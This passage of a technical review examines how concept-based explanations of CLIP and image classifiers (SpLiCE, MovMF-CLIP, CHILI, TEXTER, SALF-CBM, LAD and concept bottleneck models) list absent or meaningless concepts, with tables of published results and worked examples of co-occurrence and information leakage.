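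If someone deleted "tiger" from the vocabulary, "animal" would receive a weight of 0.35 and rank first. A weight of zero for "animal" therefore does not mean that CLIP failed to detect one. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole datasets, where nouns received most of the weight and adjectives and verbs very little. They suggest that a noun often already contains the information in those other words, as "lemon" does for "yellow" and "fruit". Leaving out redundant words is a sensible way to shorten a description, but it makes the list a poor record of which concepts are present.

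### Random vectors rebuild embeddings about as well

Bhalla and colleagues compared their caption vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors and with a dictionary of the same size that they had optimised for rebuilding COCO embeddings. They measured how closely the rebuilt embeddings matched the originals and how well they worked for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose name is most similar to the image. The caption words often rebuilt the embeddings no better than random vectors did, but they led to far better classification than either alternative.

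Bhalla and colleagues attribute the poor reconstruction to CLIP also encoding things with no semantic content, contrary to the second condition. On this account, words capture the meaning, which is what classification needs, but miss the rest, which makes up much of the distance between the rebuilt and the original embedding. This fits the results, but there are other possible reasons. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a fixed vocabulary causes errors if it does not match the concepts in the data. Bhalla and colleagues' results partly support this. Many ImageNet classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli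 and colleagues, 2026) argues that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so no sum of word embeddings can fully rebuild an image embedding.

The classification result may also make the caption words look somewhat better than they are. Zero-shot classification compares the rebuilt embedding with the embeddings of class names, which come from the same text encoder as the vocabulary. This gives a sum of text embeddings an advantage over a sum of random vectors, even if both are equally far from the image embedding.

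Whichever explanation is right, a small reconstruction error is not evidence that the words are correct, since random, meaningless vectors can achieve about the same error. If no words fit part of the embedding, choosing any word that happens to point in that part's direction still improves the objective. For instance, the unrelated word in the tiger example could have a similarity of 0.4 because of the lighting.

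### How often the right word is missing

*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) tested how often SpLiCE gives weight to a word that applies to the image. The test used 3,982 images of 278 kinds of object from THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Gemma 4, a model that accepts images, had labelled each image yes or no for 256 properties, such as "edible" and "electronic". SpLiCE's vocabulary included 174 of these property names.

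For each of the 174 words, Zhou and Gerych checked whether SpLiCE gave the word more weight in images with the property than in images without it. They used AUROC, the probability that a random image with the property gets a higher weight than a random image without it, counting ties as half. SpLiCE averaged 0.536, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With λ at 0.25, it used 13.5 words per image, and on average the exact word had a weight of zero in 92.7% of the images with the property. For 41 of the words, the weight was zero in every such image.

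Their examples follow the same pattern as the calculation above. For a tiger, "animal" had zero weight, and the words with the largest weights included "tiger", "snowy", "threatened" and "wildlife". For a strawberry, "fruit" had zero weight, while "strawberry", "nutritional" and "produce" had nonzero weights. "Edible" was missing for a tortilla and "electronic" for a stereo.

The low AUROC comes almost entirely from these missing words. If a word is active in only 7.3% of the images it applies to, the other 92.7% can at best tie with images it does not apply to, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.073 + 0.927 × 0.5 ≈ 0.537. SpLiCE's score is practically at that limit, so the 174 words were rarely active on images that lacked the property. A reader can therefore learn a fair amount from the presence of one of these words in a SpLiCE list, but almost nothing from a zero.

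The test put SpLiCE at a disadvantage in several ways. It counted only the exact name, so "wildlife" did not count as "animal". Zhou and Gerych had also merged synonyms such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy" under one name, and SpLiCE got no credit for using another. Many of the names were adjectives and broad categories, which SpLiCE seldom selects. Gemma 4 wrote the labels, which may contain errors, and was told to judge only the named object, so "snowy" could correctly describe the background and still be counted as wrong. The methods that scored higher also used a newer encoder, SigLIP 2, and were trained on about 18,000 images labeled by Gemma 4, whereas SpLiCE had no training on these labels.

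The test covers words that are missing from the list but should be in it. It does not measure how many of the 13.5 words per image were unrelated to the image, because most of those words were not among the 174.

### A laptop, a protester and a chimney

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports SpLiCE's five strongest words for a photograph of a person holding a laptop: "protester" (0.061), "rooftop" (0.041), "chimney" (0.038), "hvac" (0.033) and "roofing" (0.030). Yu and colleagues call such words irrelevant or hallucinated. Their own method, MovMF-CLIP, gave "laptop, computer, table, people, man" for the same image.

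They selected this example to promote a competing method, so it is not evidence of how often SpLiCE goes wrong. The words also may not be random. Four of the five concern roofs or building equipment, which would correctly describe the background if the person is standing on a roof. In that case, the clear failure would be the missing word "laptop". If there is no roof, the list may show the substitution effect in reverse, with several related words sharing a part of the embedding that none of them describes.

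Odd words in Bhalla and colleagues' results also have more than one explanation. For ImageNet's "face powder" class, the fifth most common word was "benefit", a cosmetics brand that appears on products in the pictures. For "kimono", the seventh was "doll", although every image showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute "doll" to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. In a user study with twenty correctly classified ImageNet photographs, participants rated SpLiCE's top six words as more relevant to the image than the concepts from two other methods, so lists like the one for the laptop are probably not typical.

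Yu and colleagues also compared the methods across COCO images. They scored each method by the distance between the embeddings of its words and those of the nouns and verbs in human captions, using a measure that depends on the worst-matching word. MovMF-CLIP scored 0.673 and SpLiCE 0.655, where higher is better. MovMF-CLIP was also much faster, taking 9.8 milliseconds per image against SpLiCE's 132.7, because it does not solve a new optimisation problem each time.

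MovMF-CLIP's lead over SpLiCE in accuracy is fragile. MovMF-CLIP sorts images into 500 clusters and labels each with its ten most frequent keywords. With three keywords per cluster instead of ten, its score falls to 0.644, below SpLiCE's. Yu and colleagues also fitted the clusters and calculated the score on the same images, COCO's validation set. In one of their examples, MovMF-CLIP also produces an unrelated word, assigning 34.5% of its description of a city street to a cluster labelled "street, sign, scissors".

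### Proposed repairs

MovMF-CLIP avoids the competition between "tiger" and "animal" because it compares an image with whole clusters. It rescales the embeddings so that no direction dominates, then estimates the probability that the image belongs to each cluster. A single cluster often gets nearly all the probability (99.66% in the laptop example). The words then describe what is common in similar photographs, and some may not apply to the image being explained, as "scissors" probably doesn't.

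GRACE, a method by Peirone and colleagues, keeps individual words but does not solve for each image separately. It starts from the similarity between the image and every word. A small network scales down the similarities for words that seem irrelevant, and a further step turns the results into shares that add up to one. Training requires that similar images stay similar after reconstruction and that each rebuilt embedding is closest to its own original, but it does not require an exact copy. This should reduce the reward for words that only fill a gap in the reconstruction. GRACE still gives "tokyo" the highest average share for ImageNet's rickshaws, and "casio g" appears among the top words for oscilloscopes and cassette players.

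Other methods discard the fixed word vectors. Zhao and colleagues find the main directions in a set of image embeddings and rotate them so that each image depends on only a few. They also test whether the embeddings have preferred directions by comparing them with randomly rotated copies. Photographs clearly passed this test, but images of pure noise did not. The test applies to the whole set of embeddings, so it can't confirm any single word in a list. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) rotate the embedding space so that a few coordinates hold most of each embedding, and name each axis with the nearest word. Participants in their user study preferred the resulting concepts to those of a sparse autoencoder, which had listed "marley" and "petrol" for a photograph of a dog. The paper does not compare the method with SpLiCE.

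In both methods the directions are at right angles, so a high value on one does not reduce the value on another. But there can be no more directions than the embedding has dimensions, and someone still has to name them. A direction that matches no word in the list is given the nearest word, as happens with DN-CBM's features.

The remaining repairs use labels. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, learn a separate group of vectors for each labelled concept and, during training, allow only the groups for concepts in the image to be active. Zhou and Gerych's ConceptBasis estimates how much each of its 256 properties changes the embedding when the others stay the same, then trains small additional networks that push the resulting directions towards right angles with each other.

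The table gives the published comparisons between these methods and SpLiCE.

| Method | What the test measured | SpLiCE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | ImageNet accuracy (unmodified CLIP: 61.9%) | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| GRACE | Correlation with human judgements of how similar two videos are | 0.509 | 0.563 |
| MovMF-CLIP | Match with COCO captions | 0.655 | 0.673 |
| SLiCC | Precision in finding COCO images that share a chosen concept | 0.683 | 0.929 |
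| ConceptBasis | AUROC for 174 named properties | 0.536 | 0.868 |

Each comparison favours the new method to some extent, because that method learned from images or labels related to its test, while SpLiCE needs only a vocabulary and two averages. The advantage is largest for SLiCC and ConceptBasis, which learned from the kind of labels that the test used. Both can name only the concepts on their lists, so they avoid words like "hvac" but cannot report anything their designers did not expect. SpLiCE's open vocabulary can reveal unexpected concepts, such as the purple flowers in nearly half of ImageNet's monarch butterfly validation images.

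ConceptBasis also shows that separating concepts can make them worse predictors. The simplest method in Zhou and Gerych's comparison takes the difference between the average embeddings of images with and without a property. Its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.868 for ConceptBasis, because the simpler method can use anything that tends to accompany the property. A direction for "animal" that includes grass and trees predicts animals better, but it also responds to a park with no animals.

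None of the tests in the table measures how often a word near the top of the list is unrelated to the image. Kubaty and colleagues made a similar count in their user study, where participants saw three concepts from each method and picked the relevant ones. They usually picked none or one of the sparse autoencoder's concepts, and picked two or all three more often with the new method. Without such a count for SpLiCE, it is not clear which repair would help most with its unrelated words. Users of SpLiCE could print each word's own similarity to the image beside its weight, and add the words with high similarity that received no weight. For the tiger photograph, the list would then include "animal", with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of zero, above the unrelated word, with a similarity of 0.4. This takes almost no extra compute, and readers would see that "animal" was left out because of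 its overlap with "tiger". It would not remove an unrelated word that is itself highly similar to the image, because that error is already in the similarities SpLiCE starts from.

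## How a concept that is absent from the image gets a high score

The likeliest cause of a false detection is that CLIP learned the concept together with its usual surroundings.

### Companions in the captions

CLIP is trained to match whole images to whole captions. If most captions that mention a surfboard belong to photographs of the sea, the sea is good evidence that a caption mentions a surfboard, and the training objective rewards CLIP for using that evidence.

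Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much such companions matter. They counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, and expressed the result as pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities that it contains a and b, respectively. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

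Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with something else, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the class. Accuracy rose steadily with the PMI of the pair. It was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%, and the gap was only slightly smaller for much larger models. When they pasted small pictures of other things onto real ImageNet photographs, the gap was 10 points.

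The objects in these tests were in the pictures, so the results show that companions affect recognition, not that CLIP detects absent objects. But a companion that helps CLIP recognise a present object should also raise the score of an absent one. Qu and Xie saw something similar in LLaVA, which uses CLIP's embeddings to answer questions about images. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" when a question involved concepts that often occur together, whatever the right answer was.

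The simplest method in Zhou and Gerych's comparison finds a concept's direction by subtracting the average embedding of images without the concept from the average embedding of images with it. The direction then points from images without the concept to images with it, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) says it should. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the image shows a surfboard, the second is 1 if it shows the sea, and each is otherwise 0. If the sea appears in 95% of the images with a surfboard and 5% of those without, the average embeddings are (1, 0.95) and (0, 0.05), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (1, 0.90). An image's score for "surfboard" is the dot product of its embedding with this direction.

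| Image | Embedding | Score for "surfboard" |
|---|---|---|
| Surfboard on the sea | (1, 1) | 1.90 |
| Surfboard in a garage | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Sea with no surfboard | (0, 1) | 0.90 |
| Street | (0, 0) | 0 |

The empty sea scores almost as high as the surfboard in the garage. The direction leans toward the sea by 0.95 − 0.05, the difference between the shares of the two groups that contain the sea. This lean would disappear if the sea were equally common in both groups, but web photographs are not balanced this way. Training a linear classifier to separate the groups does not reliably solve the problem. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), such classifiers tend to pick up noise and unrelated features, and the usual methods fit each direction without accounting for the other concepts.

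CLIP's training tends to have a similar effect, although its text encoder does not compute averages like these, because the sea helps to pick out the right image from a batch in which most images show no sea. Rao and colleagues suspect that this is how "canoeing" gets a high score.

### Measuring concept hallucination

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tested CLIP for this error in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call it concept hallucination when a model infers a concept from context rather than from its presence in the image. For each test they chose a concept (such as "wheel"), a class that normally has it (the Model T car) and a class that never does (the turnstile). They then compared CLIP's average score for the concept in three groups of images. They tested 29 such combinations and repeated the random sampling ten times for each. The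 datasets were ImageNet, CUB (bird species) and MonumAI (architectural styles).

| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often an image without the concept scored higher than an image of the same class with it. Random guessing would give a failure rate of 50%. On ImageNet, a visible wheel or paw raised the average score by 0.17, whereas belonging to a class that normally has that part raised it by 4.36, about 25 times as much. CLIP's score for a part therefore depends mostly on what kind of object the image shows.

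The comparison within a class has some weaknesses. Images in which a part is not visible include more close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say push scores up. The bird labels came from an automatic detector, whose mistakes would make any real difference harder to see. The errors are also milder than "canoeing", since a panda still has paws when they are out of view, so the experiment does not measure how often CLIP gives a high score to something that is nowhere near the scene.

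Their remedy, CHILI, tries to separate the part of the score that comes from the object from the part that comes from its context. It applies to versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from the patches. The final embedding is a sum of vectors, so the score for a concept is also a sum:

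score = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

A(i, l, h) is the amount that head h in layer l adds through patch i, and ε collects the smaller terms. Each head's amounts form a map over the image. CHILI first smooths the maps, because a few patches hold extreme values unrelated to their position. It then uses images with outlined concepts to give each head a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for heads whose maps overlap better with the outlines. The weighted sum of the smoothed maps is the object score, and the remainder is the context score.

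The object score separated images with and without the concept somewhat better than the full score did. AUROC rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Guessing gives 0.5, so the object score is still a poor detector. One likely reason is that each head has the same weight for every image. A head that usually responds to surfboards but sometimes to waves keeps its full weight when the image contains only waves. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming each head has a single role is too simple.

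They also built concept bottleneck models from the object scores alone. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, which they present as a small loss in exchange for better explanations. But accuracy would barely change if the object scores still contained most of the context, and the AUROC figures suggest they do.

### Cushions as the reason for a cat

An explanation can also list something that is in the picture but did not affect the prediction. Text-To-Concept explains image classifiers that were not trained on text. It fits a linear map (plus a constant) from the classifier's features to CLIP's image embeddings, then picks the descriptions most similar to the mapped features. It listed "cushions" for a photograph that the classifier labelled "cat".

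Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto use this example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* to introduce TEXTER, an alternative method. They argue that Text-To-Concept describes whatever dominates the picture because it compares words with the features of the whole image. When a classifier found a person in another photograph, Text-To-Concept gave "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". The predicted classes determine which descriptions are available, but not how the method ranks them.

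TEXTER isolates the features behind a prediction before it looks for words:

1. It scores how much each feature contributed to the predicted class and keeps the top six. For transformers, these are features of a sparse autoencoder, because individual neurons worked poorly.
2. It generates a synthetic picture, called a concept image, that activates those six features as strongly as possible while still resembling a natural image.
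3. It passes the concept image through the classifier and maps the resulting features to CLIP's embedding space.
4. It chooses the three closest descriptions from a list, normally of 130. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the class name, and a model that can see the photograph writes the other 30.

The first step computes contribution scores with integrated gradients. This method raises all the features from zero to their actual values in small steps, averages the class score's sensitivity to each feature over those steps, and multiplies that average by the feature's value. If the rest of the classifier is linear, the sensitivity is a constant weight, so the contribution is activation times weight, as in DN-CBM. TEXTER therefore differs from DN-CBM mainly in how it finds the words.

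For the cat, it gave "whisker spots", and for the person, "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". These are better reasons, but they would look sensible for almost any cat or person, so Yamauchi and colleagues also ran two kinds of measurement. They first checked whether the classifier gave the concept image the same label as the original photograph. For a standard vision transformer, the labels matched for 99% of 1,000 ImageNet images with the autoencoder, compared with 11% without it. For one of the older-style networks, a ResNet-50 trained with a method called DINO, the autoencoder reduced the figure from 79% to 48%, so the chosen features were often not enough to reproduce the prediction.

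The second measurement compared the chosen words with the concept images. For a standard ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for descriptions drawn at random from the list. TEXTER scored highest for all five classifiers, but it had chosen its words to match those images, whereas Text-To-Concept had matched its words to the photographs. The result shows that the two methods describe different things, but it is weak evidence that TEXTER's words are the true reasons for the classifiers' predictions.

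The list of descriptions also limits what TEXTER can reveal. If a classifier recognised cats by a photographer's watermark, the explanation would still have to come from descriptions of cats and the visible scene. "Cushions" may also have been partly right, since a classifier trained on many photographs of cats on sofas could well use the upholstery.

When a classifier labelled a picture of a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER gave "slender antennae" and "slender body segments" as reasons, although there was no insect in the picture. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier mistook twig-like pieces of the background for an insect's limbs. If so, the mention of antennae is a useful clue to the mistake.

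### When an odd concept is a true report

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected cues that CLIP really does use. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on CLIP's image encoder and estimated the relevance of each feature to the match between an image and a text. Relevance is approximately the amount by which the match, measured as cosine similarity, would fall if the feature were switched off:

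relevance ≈ activation × (rate at which the similarity changes with the activation)

Strong activation is not enough for high relevance. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the image embedding, so a feature raises it only by turning the embedding toward the text. If s is the current similarity between image and text, this requires, to a close approximation:

cos(feature, text) > s × cos(feature, image)

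For example, if s is 0.25 and the feature's direction has a similarity of 0.4 to the image embedding, its similarity to the text must exceed 0.10. A feature below that value lowers the match, and the more active it is, the more it lowers it. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests, ranking features by activation alone was a poor guide to their effect. An unrelated concept at the top of a list ranked by activation may therefore have had no influence on the match.

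To find unexpected cues, they took images that CLIP matched strongly to the wrong class name. They flagged any feature whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above its average for real images of that class, then inspected these features by hand. They sorted the failures into four groups and tested whether longer class descriptions and phrases such as "an image of a" helped CLIP separate real class images from the misleading ones.

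| Cause of the false match | Cases | Change in AUROC with fuller text |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.005 |

Fuller prompts helped when the words were ambiguous or the image contained writing, but not when CLIP had learned a misleading association between a concept and the scene. Better prompts are therefore unlikely to stop CLIP from giving "surfboard" a high score for an image of the sea with no surfboard in it.

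Writing in an image can make an explanation particularly confusing. Some of the features that Dreyer and colleagues found respond to captions, watermarks, car logos or the shape of an "O" or a zero. If a photograph shows a shop sign that reads "pizza", CLIP may score "pizza" highly even though the photograph shows no pizza. A reader looking for food would call the concept unrelated, but the explanation would correctly identify what the model used.

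Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin images. Two of the most relevant features for the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had associated redness with harmless lesions. "Red background" at the top of an explanation would have seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis, but it would have revealed a dangerous fault to a doctor.

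To reduce the fault, the researchers first subtracted the average embedding of less red images from the average embedding of redder ones, as in the surfboard example. They then added random amounts of the resulting direction to the training embeddings. After training on these embeddings, extra redness lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points.

This case is more convincing than "canoeing" or "cushions" because the researchers changed the suspected cue in the images and saw the predictions change. A similar test for the lagoon could edit a canoe into the photograph or replace the water with grass. If only the water affects the "canoeing" activation, the concept's name is misleading, and if replacing the water also changes the class score, the model relies on water.

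### What a heat map adds

Another way to investigate an odd concept is to find where in the image it comes from. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) introduce SALF-CBM, a concept bottleneck model that produces a spatial map for every concept. To make its training data, they draw a red circle at each of 49 positions on an image, producing a separate copy for each position, and use CLIP to measure how similar each copy is to each concept. The circle makes CLIP's output depend more on the marked region. They then train a layer to predict these similarities from the features of an existing network, pool each map into a single activation, and train a sparse linear classifier on the activations.

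One test of SALF-CBM used class names as the concepts and compared its maps with outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. SALF-CBM labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six established heat-map methods. Every photograph contained the object, so the test shows that the maps can locate things that are present, but not what the maps look like for things that are absent.

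There are two reasons to expect a misleading map when the concept is absent from the image. CLIP receives the whole picture with each red circle, so a circle on empty water can raise the score for "surfboard" just as the uncropped scene does. Every map also has a brightest spot, and rescaling can make a faint response look strong. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) includes a useful check on an image of an indigo bunting, a blue bird. The map for "a blue-gray body" highlights the bird, while the map for "a red face" shows almost no response anywhere. A harder check would use an absent concept that often appears in similar scenes.

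SALF-CBM can also rank an absent concept near the top because of how it calculates contributions. It measures each activation in standard deviations from the training average, multiplies it by the class weight and ranks concepts by the absolute value of the result. If a concept has a weight of −0.8 and its activation is 1.5 standard deviations below average, its contribution is +1.2, so its absence counts in favour of the class. Listing only the concept's name would make this look like a false detection, so an absent surfboard should be labelled "no surfboard" instead of "surfboard".

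Akash, Bhusal and colleagues use the same red circles differently in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), explains an existing classifier without changing it. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, and CLIP produces a map S for each. LAD then looks for a set of non-negative feature directions W that rebuilds the classifier's own features A at every position:

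A ≈ S Wᵀ

For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the map values that best rebuild the features. The final maps therefore depend on both the classifier and CLIP, and a concept that doesn't fit the classifier's features gets little weight.

A concept's number means different things in the two methods. In SALF-CBM, it is a term in the class score, because the classifier's only inputs are these numbers. In LAD, it is the concept's share of the rebuilt features, some of which the classifier may ignore for a given class. To find out whether LAD's concepts matter to the prediction, one has to remove them and check whether the prediction changes.

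On vision transformers, LAD's concept maps often failed to match the concepts' names, even though the rebuilt features gave almost the same predictions as the original ones. The map for "cold blooded" in a crocodile image highlighted the surrounding rock and water, and the map for "playful cubs" in a bear image covered the whole frame. Akash and colleagues report this as a negative result and suggest that transformers mix information from across the image too thoroughly for such maps to work. The labels also contribute to the problem, because some name properties, such as being cold-blooded, that aren't visible in any part of a photograph.

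A map can help a person check whether a concept is present, mostly by showing where to look. If the map for "surfboard" highlights a surfboard, the person can confirm the detection, but if it highlights a stretch of water, either the concept's name or the detection is wrong.

Maps are much weaker evidence that a classifier uses a concept. In photographs of skin lesions, LAD's maps were tidy and consistent, but most traced the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. Removing the concepts changed the predictions far less for these photographs than for photographs of the retina (deletion scores of 0.418 and 0.954, respectively). Akash and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on the texture inside the lesion, which the named concepts largely missed.

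## Why meaningless concept names can support accurate predictions

A concept bottleneck model can be accurate even when none of its concept names has anything to do with the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained such models to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, using either words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law or 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters as concepts. With either list, the models classified more than 85% of the images correctly, and their explanations included concepts such as "jurisprudentes", "handle" and "hboxpfschan".

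The models can predict accurately with meaningless concept names because of information leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information about the class that has nothing to do with the names. The score for an unrelated word at the top of the list can therefore make a large, useful contribution to the prediction.

Researchers had seen similar effects before. In 2023, Roth and colleagues found that adding random words to class descriptions helped CLIP classify images about as much as adding descriptions written by a language model. That same year, Yan and colleagues replaced a bottleneck model's concepts with random words and got similar accuracy, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026).

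### Why the names drop out of the algebra

Let a be an image embedding with d numbers. In many bottleneck models, each concept has a direction in the embedding space, and its score is the dot product of that direction with a. With K concepts, the directions form the rows of a K × d matrix P, and the scores are

c = Pa

A linear classifier that works directly on the embedding has a weight matrix W and computes the class scores s = Wa. If the K directions span the whole d-dimensional space, which requires K to be at least d, then the scores determine the embedding, and the matrix P⁺ = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀ recovers it as a = P⁺c. Substituting this into the classifier gives

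s = Wa = (WP⁺)c

The matrix WP⁺ is a classifier on the concept scores that gives every image the same class scores as W. The calculation doesn't use the concept names, and d directions drawn at random span the space with probability 1. Conversely, any linear classifier V on the concept scores is also a linear classifier on the embedding, with weights VP. The best accuracy is therefore the same for linear classifiers on the concept scores and on the embedding.

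Suppose the embedding has two numbers, x for water and y for feathers, and a classifier scores "duck" as 3x + 3y. A bottleneck model has two concepts, "handle", scored as h = x + 2y, and "record", scored as r = x − y. Solving for x and y gives x = (h + 2r)/3 and y = (h − r)/3, so the duck score equals 2h + r. If a duck image with no handle in it has x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, then h is 1.8 and r is 0.3, and both models correctly predict "duck" with a score of 3.9. The explanation lists "handle" at +3.6 and "record" at +0.3, which add up exactly to that score.

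DN-CBM's activations are not simple dot products, but a similar argument applies to the embedding â that its decoder rebuilds from the dictionary vectors p₁ to pₕ. For a class with the weight vector w, the score on the rebuilt embedding is

w · â = (w · p₁)c₁ + … + (w · pₕ)cₕ

Giving each feature j the weight w · pⱼ therefore reproduces any linear classifier on the rebuilt embedding. High accuracy is evidence that the SAE preserves information about the images, but not that "canoeing" is a good name for a feature.

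De Santis and colleagues show some DN-CBM explanations that pair a correct prediction with concept names unrelated to the image. For a photograph of a bridegroom, DN-CBM predicted the right class with 95% confidence, and "bejing" ranked third at +1.12, after "bridal" and "couple". For a melanoma, it predicted the right one of seven diagnoses based on "magnesium" (+0.05) and "ted" (+0.03). The melanoma result may be luck, as the model's confidence was only 17%, against 14% for a random guess. These examples are not typical, because De Santis and colleagues chose them to compare DN-CBM with their own method.

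### With fewer concepts than dimensions

When K is smaller than d, the scores determine only part of the embedding. An exact rewriting then exists only if every class's weight vector is a weighted sum of the concept directions, which is unlikely for random directions. Accuracy can still stay high, partly because real embeddings don't fill the d-dimensional space.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, analyze the case where all embeddings lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, with m much smaller than d. Every embedding then has the form a = Uz, where U is a fixed d × m matrix and z contains only m numbers. The concept scores become c = PUz, and with a random P, z can be recovered exactly from c once K reaches m. If the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding varied in only 60 independent ways, 60 random concepts would be enough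 to recover the whole embedding.

Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that, for curved surfaces, random projections approximately preserve all distances once K is large enough. The required K grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. A classifier also doesn't need to recover the embedding exactly, since the right class only has to score higher than the others.

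In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured how accuracy depends on K. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a version of CLIP with 512-number embeddings. Each concept was a phrase of one to five words drawn at random from a list of about 500,000 English words. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs.

| Random phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
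| 8 | 63.5% |
| 16 | 72.0% |
| 32 | 84.0% |
| 64 | 89.8% |
| 128 | 91.3% |
| 256 | 92.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings got 94.6%. With 64 random phrases, an eighth of the number of dimensions, the model was less than five points behind the direct classifier. With 512 phrases, it could mathematically have matched that classifier, but it did not. One likely reason is that CLIP gives all texts fairly similar embeddings, so random phrases cover some directions only weakly and the classifier would need very large weights to use those directions.

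Sensible concepts improved accuracy only slightly on this dataset. With 60 concepts, random phrases gave 89.2%, and concepts that a language model had proposed for the ten classes gave 90.9%. The gain was larger for the 200 bird species in CUB, where 400 random phrases gave 52.2% and 400 proposed concepts gave 65.1%. Telling similar species apart depends on finer differences, which a limited number of random phrases is more likely to miss. Even there, random phrases were about a hundred times as accurate as guessing.

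Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a similar comparison using random vectors with no words attached. They built post-hoc bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a finished network without changing it, for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In some models, the concept layer consisted of random unit vectors, which they kept fixed while training the classifier. As they added vectors, a linear decoder could rebuild the original embeddings more accurately, and classification accuracy approached that of a model with no bottleneck. Models with named concepts, taken from a labelled image dataset, a knowledge graph or GPT-3, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random vectors.

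They also tested whether a trained classifier can be accurate when the concept scores don't match their names. Their synthetic images each showed one object with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 combinations. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that takes the scores at face value, so that high scores for "red", "striped" and "square" mean a red striped square. For a method called VLG-CBM, the trained classifier was right about 100% of the time and the fixed rule 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. For Label-Free CBM with concept labels from CLIP, the figures were 99% and 54%. The trained classifiers had learned weights that worked even though the scores did not measure the concepts they were named after. The images were an unusually hard case for VLG-CBM because it labels concepts with an object detector trained on natural photographs.

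### How "bird pizza" comes to identify a species

Information can also leak through the labels used to train the concept layer. In VLG-CBM, a language model proposes concepts for each class. To save time, an object detector called Grounding DINO looks for each concept only in training images of the class it was proposed for. Images of all other classes count as negative examples, even if they show the concept.

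Suppose the concept "bird pizza" belongs to the cardinal, and the detector reports it in a share q of the cardinal pictures, more or less at random. The probability that an image x has a positive label is then

P(positive | x) = q × P(cardinal | x)

A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognise cardinals. Its "bird pizza" score is a score for the class, which the final classifier can use directly. If the detector instead searched images of every species and reported "bird pizza" equally often in each, the probability would be q for every image, so the label would contain no information about the species.

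De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB. They replaced every VLG-CBM concept with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word of three to eight letters, but kept each concept assigned to the same class. They included "bird" so that the detector would find the phrase in at least some images. The resulting models still made correct predictions from one or two of these concepts.

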